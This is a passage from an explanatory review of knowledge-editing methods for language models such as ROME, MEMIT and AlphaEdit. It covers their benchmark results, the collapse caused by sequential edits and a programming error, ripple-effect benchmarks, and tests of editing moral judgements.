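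| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood | Fluency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 29 minutes |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 98 seconds |
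| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 12.29 hours |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 7.44 hours |

MEMIT was the only method that inserted most of the facts and left the model able to write normal text. Its neighbourhood score fell by about ten points, so the edits affected related facts. Fine-tuning also inserted the CounterFact facts, but the model's text became extremely repetitive. MEND barely changed the model's answers on CounterFact, which is why its neighbourhood score looks good.

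ROME scores about 50 on all three CounterFact measures, as would a model that chose between the two answers at random. Yet the overall score is 50.3 for this ruined model and only 22.4 for the unedited one. Scores close to 50 on all three measures are therefore a sign of collapse, and they recur in later studies.

ROME worked well for up to ten edits but began to deteriorate at 32, while MEND was declining at six. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" attributes this to ROME's exact constraint.

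MEMIT spent 6.54 of its 7.44 hours searching for the hidden states, one fact at a time. These searches are independent, so a better program could run many at once. ROME cannot run its edits at once because each starts from the weights that the previous edit left. MEND's 98 seconds do not include the time to train its editor.

The method also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, it scored 97.2 for efficacy, 82.2 on paraphrases and 70.8 on neighbours, down from 81.6 before the edits. Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. When a batch mixed two kinds of fact, the results were close to the average for the two kinds edited separately.

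Two demonstrations used true facts. The researchers added the results of the November 2022 US elections to GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. They also inserted the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy on those stars from 53% to 86%. An accuracy of 86% is surprisingly low for facts the edit supplied directly.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Corrections seldom arrive in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and checked what each model could still do as the edits accumulated. For ROME, it used four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit should have undone an earlier one.

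ROME inserted new facts almost perfectly up to a breaking point, which came after anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 edits. But the neighbourhood score fell steadily from the start, and the model slowly lost facts that ROME had already inserted. At the breaking point, the model lost nearly all the earlier edits at once, and new edits began to fail.

The researchers also tested the models on sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference between sentences and grammatical acceptability, with 200 examples per task. With ROME, GPT-J's performance on these tasks declined gradually and then collapsed at the same point. With capped fine-tuning, the model accepted new facts throughout but forgot most of the earlier ones, so its high efficacy on the latest fact was misleading. MEND lost the earlier edits almost immediately.

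Gupta and colleagues suggest that the edited layer drifts too far from the version the rest of the model was trained with. The distance between the layer's original and edited weights grew slowly, then jumped at the moment of collapse. This fits their explanation, although the sudden jump suggests that something about one particular edit contributed along with the accumulated drift.

MEMIT, run on GPT-J in the same way with one fact per edit, lasted for about 1,400 edits. Its edits failed a little more often than ROME's, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits. GPT-J largely kept its ability on the four tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost its ability to detect paraphrases long before its breaking point.

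MEMIT could write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, but it ruined the same model after 1,400 single edits. Its formula may explain why. In a batch, K₁ contains all the new keys, so the solution balances every edit against the others. When edits come one at a time, K₁ contains only the latest key and C describes text from before the edits, so nothing in the formula specifically protects the earlier edits.

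### The edit that ruins a model

The jump at ROME's breaking point came from a single edit. When Gupta and colleagues inserted the same fact into a fresh model as the first edit, it ruined that model too. They call this a disabling edit. ROME inserts the requested fact, but afterward the model can't do other tasks, recall earlier edits or accept new ones, and its text may just repeat one word.

On their measure, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights 0.000334 from their original values on average, compared with 0.000000816 for a normal edit. That is about 400 times as far, although the paper's text describes the difference as three orders of magnitude. The facts that made MEMIT collapse did not ruin a fresh model, possibly because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers.

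Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in ROME's equations and found nothing that should produce such large updates. They then compared the equations with the released program. ROME is supposed to use the averaged key k\*. The program used this key in some places and the key k₀ from the original prompt, without the random text, in others:

Δ = (v\* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk₀)

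For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the mistake hardly matters. But it puts a product of two different keys in the denominator, and that product can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. If the program used k\* throughout, the denominator would be k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive.

In the two-dimensional example, k\* = (1, 1) and C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), so the proper denominator is 1.25. If the key without added text were (3, −0.7), the program would instead divide by 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05, and the same gap between the old and new values would produce an update 25 times as large.

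The faulty formula also explains why a disabling edit looks successful. Multiplying Δ by k₀ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\* − Wk₀, so the layer returns the requested value for the original prompt. For other keys, the small denominator does not cancel, so the layer's output can change enormously.

### Why the first word causes trouble

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mistake and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts but 0.04 for facts that caused collapse. In GPT-J, the averages were 12.78 and 0.04. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two, so the denominator accounts for nearly all of the damage.

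They then asked why only some facts have such small denominators. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful facts had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of the first position, so k\* and k₀ are no longer similar.

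When Yang and colleagues put text before the prompts for the harmful facts, the unusual keys disappeared. First tokens also had ordinary keys in the encoder of T5-3B, where they can attend to the rest of the sentence. Position plays some part, but giving the first token the second token's position code did not always prevent collapse.

Several newer models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers add a special token to the start of every input, so the subject is never first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed as well. Llama 2 also collapsed on 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts for another reason. The subjects of these facts all ended in a full stop, but the researchers did not find out why this mattered.

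### Two repairs with one remaining weakness

Gupta and colleagues (r-ROME) and Yang and colleagues (C-ROME) both repaired ROME by using the averaged key everywhere. In GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity after a harmful edit fell from 26,084.66 with the original program to 70.71 with C-ROME, compared with 68.77 for the unedited model. In GPT-J, it fell from 25,909.24 to 51.77, compared with 49.04 before editing.

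Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. They also tested p-ROME, which uses the original prompt's key everywhere.

| Version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The repair removed the sudden collapse and kept the inserted facts. ROME's very poor result in the MEMIT comparison may therefore come partly from the programming error. But with r-ROME, the weights still drifted and performance on other tasks declined, though more slowly. Its neighbourhood score was 59.52 after 5,000 edits in sequence, compared with 80.62 when the researchers made each edit on a fresh model. For single edits, the repair raised the overall score on GPT-J from 89.32 to 92.22 but made almost no difference on GPT-2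 XL.

The harmful facts are still hard to edit. C-ROME no longer ruins the model, but its efficacy on these facts was only 5.19% in GPT-2 XL, 30.59% in GPT-J and 18.65% in Llama 2. The edited layer returns the new value for the averaged key, but a prompt that begins with the subject produces a very different key.

Yang and colleagues got around this by putting one of the random texts before the prompt when querying the edited model. Efficacy then rose to 100% in both GPT models and 91.27% in Llama 2. Success on paraphrases stayed between about 17% and 33%, well below the 42% to 50% they measured for ordinary facts. The workaround is awkward because users would have to know which questions need the extra text.

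### Keeping updates away from preserved keys

These repairs stop one kind of sudden collapse but not the gradual damage. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent the gradual damage by removing from each update any part that would change the outputs for preserved keys. The exact protection of chosen concepts in diffusion models uses the same idea, but the preserved set here is a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

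The method starts with the eigenvectors of C. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero. With these as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and discards the rest. The update is then the Δ that minimises

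‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term inserts the new facts. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects the keys K_p of earlier edits, which MEMIT's original formula does not mention. There is no term for the other preserved keys because ΔPK should already be zero. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P depends only on the layer, so the method can compute it once and reuse it.

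The proof that preserved outputs do not change requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which real models rarely have. ROME's formula uses C⁻¹, which exists only if C has no zero eigenvalues at all, and in that case nothing would be left for AlphaEdit to use. Fang and colleagues therefore count any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. This gives a weaker guarantee:

‖ΔPK‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖²

The total squared change in the preserved outputs is at most a hundredth of the squared size of the update. This protects those outputs well when the update is small, but the limit loosens as updates accumulate.

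Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 for efficacy, 94.22 on paraphrases and 67.88 on neighbours, while MEMIT scored 65.65, 64.65 and 51.56. The gap was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.55 for efficacy and 95.50 on paraphrases. On neighbours, MEMIT scored 63.64 and AlphaEdit 75.48.

AlphaEdit still did a lot of damage to related facts. In Llama 3, the neighbourhood score fell by more than 21 points from its pre-edit value of 89.48. The guarantee may do little to protect these facts, because their keys resemble the edited keys and need not be in the preserved sample.

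On six general language tasks, Llama 3 performed about as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as before, while with the other methods its scores had fallen close to zero by 2,000 edits. Adding the projection to three existing methods, including MEMIT, improved their average results on the edits and the general tasks.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released program and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Their results for 2,000 edits closely matched the original efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores, but the results of longer runs were less reassuring.

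| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | Efficacy, 5,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Neighbourhood, unedited | Neighbourhood, 2,000 edits | Neighbourhood, 5,000 edits | Neighbourhood, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 | 78.05 | 66.05 | 51.31 | 51.84 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 | 83.41 | 75.70 | 51.41 | 62.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 | 89.48 | 68.96 | 49.49 | 52.86 |
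| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 | 87.14 | 66.46 | 46.72 | 44.86 |

At 5,000 edits all four models scored close to 50 on both measures, the sign of collapse seen with ROME. GPT-J's scores had recovered by 10,000 edits, which is very odd because another 5,000 edits should not repair a model that can no longer tell two answers apart. GPT-J also did not collapse on the general tasks, so a fault in the test at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely as a real recovery. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

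The general tasks are better evidence of a limit because performance on them was measured after every 1,000 edits. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp decline after about 5,000 edits. The model also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound unsafe. GPT-J was more stable, but it started with much lower scores on most tasks.

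The edited models' text was often incoherent even after 2,000 edits, when the three main scores looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the program's text generator. Replacing the generator brought the unedited models' consistency scores closer to the published ones, but text from the edited models was still poor. They could not tell whether the editing or another fault in the program caused this.

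AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 99.80 for efficacy and kept a neighbourhood score of 79.97, down only four points. With Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45.25. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the hidden state, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged. This mismatch is a plausible explanation for the failure, though the researchers did not test a corrected version.

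AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is due to how the model combines several weight matrices into one. But the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to 50 on all three measures and gave Paris and Berlin similar probabilities where one was clearly right. Something was probably wrong with the test of this model, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

### How one edit distorts other facts

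Even a correctly implemented edit can affect facts that share an internal structure with the edited one. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small model whose knowledge they controlled completely. They placed 2,048 invented entities in three different circular orders and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences describing which entities were one to four places apart. The model learned these facts with about 94% to 99% accuracy. It could also infer relationships it had not seen directly, and its internal vectors formed rings that matched the circular orders.

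The researchers then used ROME to change one fact. If the new answer was one place away from the old one, accuracy on the relations that the edit was supposed to preserve fell by 1.91 percentage points on average. If it was two places away, accuracy fell by 66.70 points, and at four places by 75.42. The rings became increasingly distorted, which the paper calls representation shattering. They measured the distortion by

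R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where D contains the distances between every pair of entities before the edit and D′ contains them afterward. R averaged about 1.8 for edits that moved an answer by one place and about 28 for edits that moved it by four. Even edits that corrected a mistake in the model's knowledge lowered its accuracy by about 22 points. In a group of such edits, greater distortion went with a greater loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

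A two-layer model with a few thousand entities has far less capacity than a language model, so these losses are probably much larger than a normal edit would cause. Nishi and colleagues therefore tried something similar with the months of the year in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits in batches of four, changing, for example, the month that comes eight months after January from September to August, July or June. Edits that moved the answer further from the truth distorted the ring of months more and lowered the model's score on a corrected version of MMLU.

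The distance effect suggests that an edit is safer when the new answer is already close to the old one inside the model. Any edit that moves an entity to a new place in a ring must change some distances, so the loss of accuracy on other facts is stronger evidence of damage than a larger R, which is not harmful by itself.

### Whether the side effects are unavoidable

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that better formulas may not solve the problem because of the geometry of hidden states. They collect a layer's hidden states from n inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which those states vary. Each direction k has a singular value σ_k, which is small if the states hardly vary along it. If an edit shifts a hidden state by c_k in that direction, the relative change is

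R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

The typical size of the original signal is σ_k/√n, so R_k measures the shift relative to that signal. For shifts of the same size, the relative change is greatest where the original signal is weakest. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 4,922.3, more than a hundred million times the smallest, 0.0000385. After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes occurred in the directions with small singular values. Even a single edit could cause a shift larger than the original signal in many directions.

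The mathematics is correct but is not enough to support the conclusion. Dividing a shift by a very small number gives a large result whether or not the rest of the model uses that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assume these directions are meaningful, and they rely on experiments to link the distortion to lost abilities. Some of the smallest singular values may also be mostly rounding error if the calculation used single precision.

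The exact protection that AlphaEdit is meant to provide would avoid this effect for preserved keys. If an edit doesn't change a key's output, c_k is zero in every direction and there is nothing to amplify. The argument still applies to keys outside the preserved sample and to the small changes that AlphaEdit's cut-off allows, which is also where a long run of edits would probably cause trouble.

Ren and colleagues report that editing weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities in their experiments, which included reasoning and sequential edits. A simple system that looked up relevant facts and gave them to an unchanged model outperformed every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tested. This objection is more practical than the geometric one, because a user who only needs current answers may have no reason to change the weights.

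The evidence for long runs of edits comes from fairly small models. The largest model edited in these studies, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion weights and received its 10,000 facts in one batch. The sequential tests used models with up to 8 billion weights. The newest models in the AlphaEdit reproduction, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Nishi and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-405B, but only to show that its vectors for months and days form rings without any editing.

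## What should follow from an edited fact and often does not

Paraphrase and neighbourhood scores don't measure whether a model's other answers are consistent with its new fact. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The model should then place the tower in Italy, list the Colosseum among the sights nearby and direct visitors to Rome. It should also stop naming the tower as a landmark of Paris. Researchers call these further changes the edit's ripple effects. The model's answers about the tower's height and builder should stay the same.

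Meng and colleagues made this edit in GPT-J, and some of the consequences followed. The edited model directed a traveller from Berlin to Rome and, when asked what was near the tower, suggested sights in Rome before naming the city.

### The Eiffel Tower in two cities

In *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Thibodeau (2022) tried ROME edits with other prompts, mostly in GPT-2. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave a route past the Colosseum. But when asked for the name of the famous tower in Rome, it still answered "Colosseum", and for the famous tower in Paris, it still gave the Eiffel Tower. In one case it named the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris and then added that it was in Rome.

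ROME's formula explains this. The edit stores the new value under the key for "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about a famous tower in Rome doesn't produce that key, so the edited layer returns nearly what it did before. Once the model writes "Eiffel Tower", the key appears and the next words place the tower in Rome. The reverse statement therefore needs its own edit, with Rome as the subject. Removing the tower from Paris would take a third edit, and it isn't obvious which tower should replace it.

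An edit can also fail to apply when the prompt describes the subject without naming it. After Thibodeau edited a model to give Jeff Bezos's mother tongue as French, the model said French whenever the prompt contained his name, but it said Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". An edit that changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English had no effect on a prompt that identified her only as the star of a film. Both cases are weak evidence, because the model may never have connected the descriptions with the people. It could have guessed French from the film and Spanish from the word "Amazon".

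Edits can also spread too far. Thibodeau edited GPT-2 to say that cheese comes from cow's poop instead of cow's milk. The model still gave its old answer for the French word "fromage", but the edit made "milk" less likely for cheddar, feta and other cheeses. Editing one of these varieties affected the others too, though a false fact about feta should not change the model's answers about gouda. Thibodeau warns that the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompts.

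### Six tests for ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure this systematically. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The six tests are:

- Logical generalisation: Prince should also become Carminowe's sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
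- Compositionality II: Carminowe should become a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- Relation specificity: other facts about Prince, such as who his mother is, should not change.

The paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the three parts add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts before the edit. This avoids the problem with the founder of Amazon.

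The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 XL on four of the tests, averaged over the three parts.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column shows the most worrying result. After the edit, the model failed on more than 60% of questions that it had answered correctly before and whose answers should not have changed. For the Eiffel Tower, these would include questions about its height and builder. CounterFact's neighbourhood score does not detect this damage.

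Average scores over all six tests ranged from 38 to 66 across the models. The subject aliasing test raised these averages, since accuracy on it never fell below 86.8%. Logical consequences were especially hard for well-known subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences was 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

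They also read 200 wrong answers for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave their old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, the models avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", or wrote something wrong or irrelevant. So most failures happened because the edit disturbed a related fact without updating it correctly.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. The benchmark has 9,218 sets of questions based on false facts and 1,868 based on real changes between 2021 and 2023. Each question links two to four facts. In one example, edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing.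 The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if GPT-J answered any of them correctly. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy when they edited the facts for one set of questions at a time. For the false facts, they used a sample of 3,000 sets.

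| Method | False facts: edits recalled | False facts: direct answer | False facts: with steps | Real changes: direct answer | Real changes: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (old answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Capped fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

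GPT-J was poor at these questions even before editing, when it knew all the individual facts, so a perfect edit would probably not raise its score much above 40%. The edited models scored far below that, even though ROME and MEMIT had inserted most of the facts successfully.

Writing out the steps helped ROME considerably, probably because the model then writes the name of the edited subject, which produces the key that the edit needs. MEND came surprisingly close to the unedited model on real changes, which all concern who holds a position. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is unusually good at editing such facts.

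### Putting the new fact in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and state the new fact before the question. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On false facts about random subjects, LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, averaged 82.5 on RippleEdits with this sentence and 48.7 with ROME. GPT-NeoX averaged 81.0 with the sentence and 58.3 with ROME.

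Even when the prompt stated the recent facts, GPT-3 handled some of their consequences badly. It averaged 82.8 on these facts but scored only 33.3 on logical generalisation. In a sample of 100 logical generalisation questions, it avoided answering 49. Avoiding a question is less harmful than giving a confident wrong answer, but the user still doesn't get the updated fact.

Thousands of corrections can't all go in every prompt, so Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores them outside the model and looks them up as needed. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to each. A search program then finds the stored edit closest to each smaller question. The model checks whether that edit contradicts its tentative answer and, if so, uses the edit instead. MeLLo can retrieve a different edit at every step, whereas SERAC retrieves one per question.

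With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts correctly, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with the steps written out. When the store held the edits for all 3,000 sets of questions, accuracy fell to 14.2% for MeLLo and 5.4% for MEMIT. MeLLo did much better with GPT-3.5, a stronger model, answering 85.5% correctly even with all 1,868 real changes in the store. The method depends on the search program finding the right edit at each step and on the model following the instructions, which newer models generally do better.

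### Why the consequences are uneven

Part of the explanation may be the order in which a model recalls facts. To name the country of the world's tallest building, it must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall where it is. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models take the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. If an edit at layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, but the model doesn't identify the building until layer 12, the model has already passed the edited layer by the time it needs the location.

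He and colleagues tested this by using ROME to edit facts at different layers of GPT-J, then asking two-step questions that the model had to answer directly. When they edited the first fact, accuracy was 28.3% at layer 5 and 3.3% at layer 20. When they edited the second, it was 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20. This fits the explanation, although late edits also generalised worse to rewordings.

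They then wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20, so that a copy would be available whenever the model needed it. Average accuracy rose from 16.1% for layer 5 alone to 31.6%. But the CounterFact neighbourhood score, measured on 100 edits, fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became very repetitive.

Much of that gain may not come from reasoning. All of it came from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose to 39.8%. In those tests the inserted answer, such as "Spain", is also the right answer to the two-step question, so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will score well. When the edit changed the first fact, the inserted answer was wrong for the two-step question, and accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

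*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) looks for the cause in gradients. It proposes a measure called GradSim, which compares the gradients of the edited fact and a related fact, as an indicator of whether the change will carry over. The basic idea is easy to see for fine-tuning. A small step of size η against the edited fact's gradient gₑ changes the loss on a related fact, whose gradient is gᵣ, by about

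−η gₑ · gᵣ

Learning the first fact also helps the second if their gradients point in similar directions, but hardly changes it if the gradients are perpendicular, even if the two facts are closely related logically. The paper tests the measure on ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. The formula is only a rough guide to these edits because neither method simply follows the gradient.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) focuses on unwanted changes and attributes them mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal vectors. Thibodeau's cheese example fits both accounts, because the edit spread to words that the model represents similarly but did not reach "fromage", the French word for cheese.

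### When nobody can say what should follow

Most of this research assumes that an edit has a definite set of consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) objects that researchers have treated editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a reasoner should change its beliefs after accepting something new, which has no settled answer. It describes twelve open problems with defining the task, building benchmarks and assuming that language models have beliefs to edit. One is that users want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences.

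An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, leaves open whether the tower was moved there or has always stood there. If workers moved it from Paris last year, its builder and early history stay the same. If it has always stood in Rome, it can't have been part of the Paris World's Fair of 1889, and perhaps a different company would have built it. A reader commented on Thibodeau's post that editing a model's understanding would be an underspecified task even with ideal tools.

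Benchmark designers have to decide what should follow from an edit. Cohen and colleagues say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change the language spoken there, but that surely depends on when and how the border moved. They also say that giving Prince a new brother, Carminowe, should not affect who Prince's mother is. Yet one of their rules for generating tests assumes that siblings have the same mother, which would mean that Prince and Carminowe share one. Some low scores may therefore reflect disputable answers in the benchmark. This is less of a problem for edits based on real changes, since their answers can be checked against the facts, and ROME and MEMIT did very badly on those too.

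Other consequences are only probable. In an invented example, 80% of the landmarks in Rome have Italian architects. If a tower whose architect is unknown turns out to be in Rome, a reasonable person should be about 80% confident the architect was Italian. Someone who already knows the architect should not change their mind. A benchmark with one correct answer per question can't test for this. "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" therefore proposes a partly synthetic setting where researchers can compare an edited model with an ideal reasoner. This gives the edit a definite right answer, but the setting is much simpler than the world people ask models about.

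The paper also criticises the claims earlier researchers chose to edit. One of them, that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, is too imprecise to have clear consequences.

### Editing moral judgements

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied editing to moral judgements. Their benchmark has more than 1,200 edits, divided among four ethical theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; virtue ethics, which looks at character; and care ethics, which looks at relationships. GPT-4 generated the examples. Each edit replaces a usual judgement with an unusual one, such as that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

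The researchers tested rewordings of the action, such as "bending the rules during an exam", separately from rewordings of the verb, such as "exemplifies" for "demonstrates". Besides the methods described earlier, they tested LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, are for GPT-2 XL on 1,200 specific actions.

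| Method | Exemplar | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME has the same weakness here as with the founder of Amazon, because it treats the action as the subject and rewording the action changes the key. In a smaller test with 30 broad actions per theory, ROME's score on reworded actions was 0.47 in Llama 2 and 0.30 in GPT-2 XL.

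Ripa and Davies conclude that editing can change a model's moral outlook, but they tested only which word completes a short sentence. They didn't test whether the edited model would help a student cheat or think that a teacher should punish one. Some of the edits hardly concern morality, such as changing the benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism. For care and virtue ethics, the unedited model also had almost no preference for the usual judgement, so there was little to overturn.

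The specificity scores are not very informative either. Ripa and Davies measured the absolute change in a word's probability on neighbouring prompts and found values close to zero for every method, including fine-tuning. If the word was already improbable, halving its probability would barely affect this score. They acknowledge that their test of specificity was limited.

Ripa and Davies suggest, based on LoRA's strong results, that moral judgements may be spread more widely through a model than facts are. Testing that would require running the same comparison on facts. Their 2024 research also used old models, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and a 2023 version of Llama, so the results are weak evidence about current models, which developers train extensively to respond to moral questions in particular ways.

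## Whether edits hold in ordinary use and whether the old fact is gone

Most tests of an edited language model ask it to complete a sentence or to choose between two answers. In ordinary use, people put other text before a question, let the model write until it stops, and read everything it wrote. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this difference changes the results. They took 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three standard question-answering datasets and edited each model only on the questions it had got wrong. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, so edits could not interfere with one another.

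### Giving the model part of the answer

The usual test goes through the right answer one token at a time. At each step it gives the model the question x and all the earlier tokens of the right answer, then checks whether the model's top prediction is the next token. For an answer of n tokens, the score is

(1/n) Σ 1[ argmax P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = yₜ ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is useful in training, but in a test it hides mistakes. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is one token. A model that starts with "Albert" has given a wrong answer. But the test then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model may well continue with "Conrad" and "Röntgen", which gives it a score of two out of three. The test also ends after the third token, so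 anything the model would have added doesn't count.

Yang and colleagues compared this with a more realistic test. They put task instructions before the question and let the model continue from its own words until it reached a natural stopping point, such as a full stop. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the answer was right. The table gives the success rates on the exemplars themselves. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME is the repaired version, and GRACE and WISE add a separate memory to the model.

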